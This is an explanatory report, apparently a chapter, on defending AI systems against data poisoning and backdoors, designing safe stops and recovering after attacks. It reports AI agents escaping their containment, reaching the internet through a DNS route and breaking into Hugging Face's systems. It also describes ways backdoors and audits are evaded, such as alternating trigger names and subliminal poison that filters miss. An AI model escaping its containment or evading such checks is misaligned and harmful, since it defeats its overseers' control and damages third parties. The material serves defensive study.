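The classifier stopped one of the four attacks, and no other defence in the table stopped any. With the statistical methods, the attacks still succeeded 30 to 82 per cent of the time. The word-frequency filters and judges each flagged at most 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. However, the same word-frequency filter and judge caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, and informed judges caught all the poison in four subtler datasets.

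On GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the success rate of the Reagan attack by more than two-thirds and that of the Catholicism attack by half, which is more than the marginal effect Draganov and colleagues describe. The rate for the United Kingdom attack rose by 16 points, but with only 50 questions that difference could be chance.

It is not clear how the preference gets through. One item that the informed judge removed from the United Kingdom data listed "bin liners", which the paraphraser turned into "trash bags". The researchers suspect that many much fainter associations survive, and that models recognise them because they learned similar ones from their original training text. This would explain why open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in wording, produced more effective poison.

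The main limitation is that, unless stated otherwise, every example in these datasets came from the poisoned teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned ones, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The results are therefore most relevant to a developer who buys a whole dataset from one supplier or generates it with somebody else's model. An attacker who can slip a few hundred examples into a large collection would probably achieve little this way. The planted behaviour was also mild, and the researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

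The researchers also audited the trained models. They asked each model directly about its preferences and had another model judge whether something was wrong. It detected a problem in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30 per cent of the tests of a clean model. Petri, a tool in which one model questions the model being audited and another assesses the conversation, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. The researchers then built a backdoored version, trained on half poisoned and half clean data, that favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Direct questioning worked much less well on this version, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to mention it.

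### Finding and removing backdoors

Other defences look for traces that poison leaves inside the model or in its answers. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters fine-tuning data by examining how each example would change the model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) audits a finished model by comparing it with the one it was built from. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove a backdoor without finding it first.

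| Method | What the defender needs | Result | False alarms or side effects | Attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | The fine-tuning data | Found every poisoned example | Discarded 2.8% of clean data on average, 10.6% at worst | One evasion tested, which failed |
| Localize-and-Detect | The original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | Identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models | Flagged 1 of 30 clean models | Several tested, and one evaded it |
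| Dummy backdoor | The weights and knowledge of the attacker's aim | Cut attack success from 55–93% to 0–7% | Quality fell by up to 0.6 points out of 10 | Not tested |

GradSentry computes the slope of the loss for each example, which shows how training on that example would change the weights. It looks only at the model's last layer, where the slopes form a matrix, and breaks that matrix down into 16 main directions. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of the total that belong to each direction, the score is

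H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is 0 if everything lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16 directions. Poisoned examples had higher scores than clean ones, probably because the model learns both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger from them. The method sets its threshold in the gap between the two groups' scores.

GradSentry detected every poisoned example in the main tests, but all four attacks taught the model to add the same kind of text, a malicious link, to its answer. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attack like Phantom Transfer, whose examples contain no such addition. They did test an attacker who knew the method and tried to disguise the poison with extra ordinary text and longer genuine answers, and GradSentry still found every example. They acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search directly for poison with a low score,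 but left that test for later.

Sun and colleagues studied models that insert specific content whenever they perform a certain task, such as naming one country in every verse they write. Their audit first compares the word probabilities of the fine-tuned and original models on 141 tasks and selects the three tasks on which they differ most. It then collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

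The audit worked better against more effective attacks, identifying 45 of the 53 Llama models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60 per cent of answers. But when the researchers took the poisoned task off the list, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed the audit. An attacker who alternated between five names for the same thing also escaped detection, because no single name appeared often enough.

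A false alarm from this audit does more harm than one from GradSentry, because it may lead a company to reject a whole model rather than discard a single example. If a site screens 1,000 models, one of which is poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 30 means that about 33 clean models would fail the audit. The audit would have a slightly better than even chance of catching the poisoned one. It is therefore more useful for choosing which models to inspect closely than for deciding which to ban.

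Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor with a trigger they know, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This also weakens the attacker's backdoor, apparently because both rely on similar changes inside the model. In the main tests, both backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning a poisoned Llama model on examples of refusals was much less reliable, leaving attack success rates of 24 to 88 per cent. Another published method cut one backdoor's success rate to 8 per cent, but it also lowered the model's quality score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

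The weakness is that the defender has to guess what the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, removed them one at a time, and found a similar pattern. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model state a fixed name mostly survived the removal of the others. All the triggers in this study had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that form. Neither group tested backdoors designed to survive this defence, though both recognise that an attacker could try to build one.

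These methods also transfer poorly from one kind of attack to another. Sun and colleagues found that an existing scanner that reconstructs hidden triggers detected the trigger in two of four models that had one, but flagged none of 18 models poisoned by task, which have no trigger to reconstruct. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks and defences under the same conditions and found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another. Running several defences can help if they miss different attacks, but a developer can't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often all of them will fail, because an attacker can design poison to get past all of them.

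### Records that help later

Several of these methods require data or models that a developer might otherwise throw away. GradSentry needs the fine-tuning data, and the audit by Sun and colleagues needs the original model. A company that keeps only the final weights can use neither, nor any better detector published later that needs the same material. Developers should therefore keep the original model, every dataset they used, hashes of both, and a record of who supplied each part of the data.

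If a supplier turns out to be compromised, the developer can use this provenance record to identify which models were trained on that supplier's data and which examples to leave out when retraining. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of both the data and the trained model, which is sensible given how little the filters caught.

### Numbers or procedures?

Voting and smoothing can support a numerical requirement. For example, a regulator could require that, for at least half of a given set of road signs, the model's answer provably stays the same when an attacker adds or removes up to 20 training examples. Levine and Feizi met that standard in 2020. An auditor can check it by counting votes, without imagining what the attacker might do. The guaranteed number of examples may still be too small to be useful, and a developer may have to accept a less accurate model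 to reach it.

Test results for filters, audits and removal methods apply only to the attacks tested. A regulator could still set a pass mark, such as (with invented figures) detecting 80 per cent of a stated set of successful attacks while flagging no more than 5 per cent of clean models. A developer who passes has shown that the defence works against those attacks, but not that the model is free of backdoors. Scores for resisting prompt injection have the same weakness and also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets.

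Requiring a procedure makes more sense for these defences. Developers should screen the data, compare the finished model with its predecessor, and pay people who know the defences to try to get past them. They should repeat the tests when the model changes or a new kind of attack appears. Record-keeping can also only be required as a procedure, but it is cheap and easy to check, and a developer who neglects it usually can't make up for the missing records after an attack.

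## When should an AI system stop, and what makes stopping safe?

None of these defences rules out a successful attack, so an operator has to decide in advance what the system should do when something looks wrong. Switching it off is right for some machines, such as a metal press, where stopping halfway through a stroke wastes a piece of metal. But an aircraft crashes if its engines and flight controls stop in mid-air. The two could run the same software, so the operator can't tell from the AI model alone whether stopping is safe. That depends on the whole system, including its machinery and the people who rely on it.

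### Ways to stop or keep going

A fail-safe design moves to a safe state when something fails. On many trains, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. An airliner over the ocean can't stop, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep performing their essential function after a failure. This usually requires spare components, which help against an attacker only if the same attack doesn't disable them too.

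Degraded operation means continuing at lower speed or with fewer functions. A car whose sign reader can no longer be relied on might slow down, drive to the hard shoulder using its other sensors, and stop there.

Some safe states involve movement. Cars and helicopters can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft may have to fly in a safe circle and a spacecraft may have to enter a safe orbit, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The circling aircraft uses up fuel, so its safe state has a time limit.

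The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column of the table adds what an attacker might exploit.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Possible problem under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A raised load may fall, or a heavy wheel may keep spinning |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | An intruder in the controller may prevent the stop from finishing |
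| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and the power stays on | An intruder may start the machine again |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 1 is often gentler, but it relies on the controller for a few more seconds. Designers can add a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whatever the controller is doing.

### A simple controller as a backup

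In 2001, Lui Sha described a design called Simplex in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks how close it is to a dangerous condition. If the machine gets too close, a simple controller that engineers have thoroughly verified takes over. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and update software on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to deep learning. Hobbs and colleagues use the term run-time assurance for Simplex and related designs that check and correct a controller's commands during operation.

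One of these systems, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified "complex controller" in this case was the pilot, but the method is the same with a neural network.

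The monitor has to act before harm becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A car is recoverable only if the distance d to the wall is at least its stopping distance:

d ≥ v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a is how hard it can brake. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 25 metres.

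Switching at 25 metres would be too late, because the complex controller may accelerate towards the wall between two checks. Suppose the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. By the next check, the car could be 2 metres closer and need almost 0.8 metres more to stop, so the monitor should hand over at about 28 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general technique of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the system can change and the time until the next check.

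If the car is inside the smaller region, nothing the complex controller does before the next check can make the car unrecoverable. If the car is outside it, the simple controller takes over while the car can still stop. This proof of safety doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so it holds even if somebody has poisoned the training data, planted a backdoor or altered the weights. Developers also don't have to repeat the proof when they update the model.

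For more complicated machines, engineers rarely know the exact boundary of the recoverable region. They can calculate a cautious approximation in advance, which is quick to check but may make the backup take over much too often. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate what the backup would do from the current position. This lets the machine operate more freely but needs more computing and an accurate model of the machine, and errors matter more as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fixed approximations remain overcautious for nonlinear systems.

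A system can even use a backup that nobody has verified. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof with checks during operation. Before the system accepts a new command, it checks that a complete plan for reaching safety would still exist afterwards. If the check fails, it carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The checking program must still be trustworthy.

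Designers must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. In the traditional design it never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Some later systems return control as soon as the machine is back in the safe region, which can cause rapid switching. Others wait for a separate release condition, such as a person's approval. Waiting is better under attack, because an immediate return would let a compromised controller try again every few seconds. Phan and colleagues retrain the neural network after it gives an unsafe command. That makes sense after an ordinary error, but an attacker who controls the inputs could also poison the retraining.

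### What has to stay independent of the AI

The proof assumes that the monitor receives the car's true speed and distance and that the simple controller can apply the brakes. An attacker may be able to make either assumption false without tampering with the complex controller.

If the monitor runs on the same server as the AI model, an intruder who takes over the server can disable both. If both rely on the same camera, one altered sign may mislead both. A second neural network may not help much, because learned components often share faults. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or types of sensor over copies. A monitor for a camera-based car could use radar, for example, and run on its own processor with its own power supply. The monitor and the model should also have separate update systems, or an attacker with one stolen password could replace the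 software in both.

A stop button that opens a switch in the motor's power line works whatever the AI's software is doing, but one that sends a message to that software works only if the software processes it. Under the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to halt them in a safe state, and a button that relies on the AI's own software could fail when they need it.

The backup can fail too, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking for regular "heartbeat" signals from its components and for readings outside a reasonable range. If the F-16's navigation sensors failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so it doesn't intervene when a subsystem it relies on has failed. This is sensible for accidental failures, but it also lets an attacker who can fake a failure switch off the protection. Someone should therefore investigate a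 disabled backup as a possible attack. Safety engineers use safety integrity levels to specify how rarely a protective function may fail, but those figures are hard to apply to failures that somebody causes deliberately.

### Is there enough time?

Even a perfectly independent backup is useless if it acts too late. The condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

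Consider a water treatment plant where an AI model sets how much chlorine a pump adds. All the figures here are invented. An attacker makes the model order a huge dose, and the overdosed water will reach the pipe to customers in 60 seconds. A sensor detects the excess within 15 seconds, a simple controller takes 1 second to decide, and the pump and outlet valve take 10 seconds to shut. The total is

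15 + 1 + 10 = 26 seconds

so there are 34 seconds to spare.

That margin is easy to use up. If an engineer requires three high readings in a row, 15 seconds apart, to avoid false alarms, detection takes 45 seconds and the total rises to 56. If instead a person has to approve the shutdown and takes 40 seconds, the total is 65 seconds, and some overdosed water gets out. The controller should therefore shut the valve and let a person review the decision afterwards. Engineers also have to use the slowest plausible times in this calculation, because an attacker can wait until the system is slow to respond.

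Now suppose the attacker also falsifies the chlorine readings. The sensor keeps showing a normal level, and nobody notices until a technician tests a sample by hand an hour later. Detection alone takes 3,600 seconds, so a faster valve would make no useful difference. The danger is realistic, because researchers have hidden attacks on a water-treatment system by altering only a few sensors. A second chlorine sensor on separate wiring makes the original calculation valid again, provided the attacker can't reach that sensor too.

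A physical limit works without detecting anything. The concentration of chlorine in the water is

concentration = chlorine added per second / water flow per second

Suppose the plant treats 100 litres of water a second and normally adds 200 milligrams of chlorine to it, giving a concentration of 2 milligrams per litre. Suppose also that harm begins above 10 milligrams per litre. A pump that can deliver 2,000 milligrams a second could raise the concentration to 20 milligrams per litre, but a pump physically limited to 400 milligrams a second could raise it only to 4, regardless of the model's commands or the sensor readings.

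The limit has to hold at every flow, though. If the attacker reduces the water flow to 25 litres a second, the smaller pump can still raise the concentration to 16 milligrams per litre. A mechanical switch that stops the pump when the flow drops below 50 litres a second would keep the concentration at or below 8 milligrams per litre.

Too little chlorine is also dangerous, and no limit on the pump prevents it. If the plant shuts its outlet until the dose is right again, it can supply customers from a storage tank for perhaps six hours. Like the aircraft flying in circles, the plant can stay in its safe state only for a limited time, so its operators have to fix the problem or switch to manual dosing before the tank is empty.

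### When many systems stop at once

On 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in San Francisco traffic during a power cut, though nobody had attacked them. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire had cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. The outage also disabled traffic lights and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some of the cars stopped abruptly before a junction, and others stopped in the middle of one, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

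Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they occasionally ask for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and the resulting backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion.

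This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes half a minute, so they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. At 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will stand still for five minutes. This delay occurs even though each car is behaving cautiously, because they all depend on the same small group of people at the same time.

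The stopped cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars before others, which is hard if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo suspended the service a little after 7 p.m., according to the local news site Mission Local (2025), and said on Sunday afternoon that its cars were back on the roads. Waymo had told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was much safer than stopping in a junction, but it required working cars and a plan for the whole fleet.

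The company has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. The outage information is therefore also worth protecting, since false information might make the cars less cautious when they should be asking for help.

Operators need to test what happens when hundreds of systems lose the same service at once, because a test of one car at one unlit traffic light would not have revealed the problem. The next failure may also happen during something worse than a power cut. Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis freezing in an earthquake, flood or fire.

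### Provoking a shutdown on purpose

An attacker's easiest way to stop a system may be to trigger its safety functions. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The earlier calculations for road signs suggest that making a false sign appear is much easier than hiding a real one, so a car that brakes whenever it detects a stop sign may be vulnerable to this kind of attack. The memory attack on graphics cards could similarly stop a card by causing errors that force a reset.

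A more sensitive monitor misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Suppose that the readings imply a probability q of real danger, that ignoring real danger costs M, and that a needless stop costs F. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

q > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the system should stop as soon as q, the probability of danger, exceeds 1 per cent.

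The right balance varies between systems. A lift should keep its doors open at the slightest sign that someone is in the way, because at worst a false alarm makes people take the stairs. Auto GCAS must have very few false alarms. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers had the system intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late.

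Requiring repeated high readings before a shutdown can greatly reduce accidental false alarms. The chlorine sensor in the example takes about 2.1 million readings a year. If one in 10,000 is wrongly high and each high reading triggers a shutdown, the plant shuts down needlessly about 210 times a year. If the controller waits for two high readings in a row and the errors are independent, that falls to about once in 48 years. Waiting for the second reading delays detection by another 15 seconds, which is acceptable at this plant.

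But an attacker who controls the sensor can send two false readings as easily as one, so the 48-year figure applies only to accidents. A vote among separate sensors protects better. If there are n sensors and the system stops when at least k report danger, an attacker must control k sensors to force a stop and n − k + 1 to prevent one.

| Rule for stopping | Sensors needed to force a stop | Sensors needed to prevent a stop |
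|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 reports danger | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 report danger | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 report danger | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 report danger | 3 | 3 |

With two sensors, a single compromised sensor can always either force a stop or prevent one. With three sensors and a majority vote, it can do neither. This assumes the attacker has to compromise each sensor separately, which is not true if the sensors all share a network connection with one password.

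False alarms also wear down the people who deal with them. An attacker could trigger false alarms repeatedly until the operators raise the threshold or disconnect the monitor, and then start the real attack. Operators should treat a sudden run of false alarms as a possible sign of an attack.

No threshold solves the problem completely, so it helps to make stopping less harmful. If the water plant has a full storage tank, an attacker who provokes a shutdown achieves little, although repeated shutdowns could eventually drain the tank. The plant could also respond to a doubtful alarm by switching from the AI model to a fixed dose, and shut the outlet only when a second sensor confirms the danger. For a fleet of cars, a central stop command should make them pull over and park. If the command froze them instantly, an attacker who stole its password could block a whole city.

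### Stopping models in a data centre

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an AI training run can usually be stopped without hurting anyone, though the developer loses time and money. The developer can therefore reasonably stop a run on a fairly weak suspicion, as long as the stop works.

OpenAI has published an unusual amount about how it stops its AI systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. For research, the company built a central halt system that covers every job in which a model produces output. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

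A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), describes how OpenAI stops a training job. Other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output from a server, the server checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the permission check, which lets a job continue briefly on an earlier approval. OpenAI is working towards an instant stop.

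If a halt takes half a minute, 1,000 agents that each take one action every five seconds can take 7,000 more actions before it is complete. Stopping a model's output doesn't by itself stop a program that the model has already started on another machine.

Control Room is fail-safe in the sense that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An attacker who disables it can stop OpenAI's frontier research but can't free a job from its control. That trade-off is good for a research laboratory but would be bad for a service that hospitals rely on. OpenAI uses separate arrangements for its public models.

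An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why the halt mechanism matters as much as the alarm. A model in a restricted environment gained internet access that OpenAI had not planned. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In the timing condition, these delays add up to roughly 15 + 3 + 150 = 168 minutes. A working automatic halt of 35 seconds would have reduced the total to less than 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection.

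The alert itself was fast by OpenAI's own standard. According to an earlier TechSpot report, the company had set a target in August of raising an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It also required work to pause if staff couldn't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Work therefore stops when staff are unsure, but the stop can come up to an hour after the suspicious activity. That delay may be acceptable for a model in an isolated environment, but it is far too long for one that has reached the internet.

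OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model working on an information-search task discovered that it could send queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into network addresses, as Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. No outside attacker was involved. OpenAI set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap, and carrying out further tests in which people or models try to break out. It planned to start a fresh training run rather than continue training the model involved.

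OpenAI now trains its models offline. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new environment. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

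The tests were worth doing, but they can't show that no other way out exists. OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks in the summer to improve its security after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The September escape happened about a month after OpenAI announced those improvements.

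## How is an AI system restarted after an attack?

To resume training after its September pause, OpenAI mainly had to close a gap and test the repair. After a deliberate attack, the operator also has to find out what the attacker changed and restore a version from before the change. For ordinary software, that usually means reinstalling a trusted copy, but a model's stored copies may also be poisoned, because poisoned data can enter the training set months before anyone notices.

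### The steps and how each can fail

1. Contain the attack. The operator cuts off the attacker's access and moves the system to a safe state. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, suggests reducing the model's access to data, tools and networks, or disabling its autonomy. If the operator closes only the route that somebody noticed, the attacker may still have another.
2. Preserve the evidence. Investigators copy the logs, the training data, recent inputs and the weights, both on disk and in memory. Restarting a server erases its memory, and with it perhaps the only proof that someone altered the weights there.
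3. Date the compromise. The important date is the earliest one on which the attacker could have changed something, which may be long before the first visible sign. An intruder who controlled a machine may also have edited its logs.
4. Choose a known good state, meaning a stored version of the data, weights, code and configuration that there is reason to believe predates or escaped the attack. All four have to be clean. A clean model that searches a poisoned document collection will still give wrong answers.
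5. Rebuild the machines. Administrators reinstall the software and firmware from trusted copies and replace every password and key the attacker could have read. A single missed key can let the attacker back in, as Aqua Security's incomplete replacement of credentials did before the LiteLLM attack.
6. Restore or retrain the model. If the poison is still in the dataset, the next training run can plant the backdoor again.
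7. Test the result. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, so testers also need to look for the behaviour the attacker planted.
8. Return in stages, starting with a few users or limited permissions. An attacker who expects this may wait until the system is fully back before using a backdoor.
9. Record who authorised the return, which version they approved and on what evidence. If nobody has to sign, pressure to resume the service can lead staff to skip the earlier steps.

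Most of this is standard practice for any computer system, and there is still little official guidance specific to AI. NIST published the third revision of SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, in 2025. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asks which real incidents would justify new guidance. The draft profile covers AI recovery briefly, noting that operators need earlier versions of the model, and perhaps its datasets, as well as the code. The incident response document from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, includes a scenario about fine-tuning with mislabelled data. ETSI's EN 304 223 also has clauses on recovery.

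*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. NIST plans separate work on each. A single incident can involve both, as one did at Hugging Face two months later.

### Hugging Face's recovery

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

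Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By 27 July, when the company published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the list had grown. According to Dubach, the agents had reached five customer datasets, an internal database, production clusters and a small set of source-code repositories, and had opened one secret store that held 136 keys. An operator who replaced only the keys on the first list could easily have missed some, but Hugging Face had already begun replacing secrets more widely as a precaution.

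The agents had also obtained permission to change files, so the company had to check whether they had used it. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and verified that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. It found no unauthorised changes to its source code, and no writes to its database from the machines it examined. These checks matter most to people who download its models, since an altered model could have spread to everyone who built on it. But the checks covered only the logs and machines that investigators examined, so they don't rule out undetected changes.

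Hugging Face fixed the flaw that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company. Other operators should choose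 and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face later corrected the dates, saying that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those inside its infrastructure. Either way, any backup more than a week old predated the attack, but poisoned training data can go unnoticed for much longer than a week.

### How far back backups have to reach

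Suppose a company trains its model on new data every week and saves a checkpoint at the end of each week. Poisoned data enters the training set in week 10, and somebody finds it in week 18. The last clean checkpoint is from week 9. If the company keeps checkpoints for six weeks, the oldest one left is from week 12, so every checkpoint it could restore was trained on the poisoned data.

To still have the week 9 checkpoint in week 18, the company must keep backups for at least

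18 − 9 = 9 weeks

More generally, if poison can go unnoticed for a time D and the company saves a checkpoint at intervals of I, the retention period R has to satisfy

R ≥ D + I

Here D is 8 weeks and I is 1 week. With a checkpoint only every four weeks, R would have to be 12 weeks, because the last clean copy could be almost four weeks older than the poison. R must also cover any time between the discovery of the poison and the moment someone switches off automatic deletion. If investigators take three weeks to work out when the poison entered, and backups are still being deleted during that time, nine weeks of weekly backups are no longer enough. The operator should therefore stop deleting backups as soon as anyone suspects an attack.

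Nobody knows D in advance. A backdoor with a rare trigger could stay hidden for years, so nine weeks is the answer for this attack but not a safe general rule. A company can keep every weekly checkpoint for a few months and one per quarter for much longer. Storage is manageable for a medium-sized model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, and a year of weekly copies takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Resuming training exactly where it stopped requires additional data that can be several times larger than the weights, but storing it still costs much less than training the model again. The backups also have to be somewhere an intruder can't alter or delete them.

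Once investigators know what the attacker planted, they can test old checkpoints for it. If week 9 is clean, they try a later one, and if that shows the behaviour, they try one in between. Halving the range each time takes about five tests for 18 checkpoints. But the behaviour may first appear in a later week than the poison did. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. A checkpoint that had already learned from 100 would pass the test, and further poison might then complete the backdoor. Later clean training can also weaken a backdoor, so a checkpoint that passes may be more recent than one that fails.

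Records of who supplied the data, and when, give a safer date to restore from. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, describes a machine learning bill of materials, an inventory of the models, datasets, parameters and training configurations behind a system. If the inventory shows that training first used the suspect supplier's data in week 10, the company should go back to the week 9 checkpoint, even if the checkpoints from weeks 10 to 12 behave normally.

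### Rollback, retraining or unlearning

Restoring the week 9 checkpoint is fast, but the model loses everything it learned in the following nine weeks, including corrections of earlier mistakes. The alternatives are to retrain the model without the suspect data or to try to remove the poison's effect from the current model, which is called machine unlearning. The table assumes that training began in week 1 and that each week took the same amount of computing.

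| Method | What the company needs | Computing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore week 9 | A clean checkpoint | Almost none | The model is nine weeks out of date |
| Restore week 9, then retrain on later data without the suspect source | A clean checkpoint, the data and records of its sources | Up to 9 weeks' worth | Poison from another source remains |
| Retrain from the beginning without the suspect source | All the data and records of its sources | Up to 18 weeks' worth | Poison from another source remains |
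| Unlearn the poison | The current model and at least some of the poisoned examples | 1.8 weeks' worth, if the limit is a tenth of the original training | Some of the planted behaviour remains |

A company with a clean checkpoint can combine the first two methods by running the old version while it trains the new one. A company without one may want to keep the poisoned model in service and repair it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* notes that training has already cost a lot and that developers may prefer updating a model to stopping it abruptly. Keeping a poisoned model running is reasonable for a film recommender but dangerous for a system that controls machinery.

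Retraining removes the influence of only the data that the company leaves out. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that if investigators identify only part of the poison, the rest can plant the same trigger in the new model. If an attacker added 500 documents and investigators found half, the remaining 250 would have been enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in every model that Souly and colleagues trained. Leaving out the whole suspect source is therefore safer than leaving out just the examples that look wrong, even though it also throws away good data.

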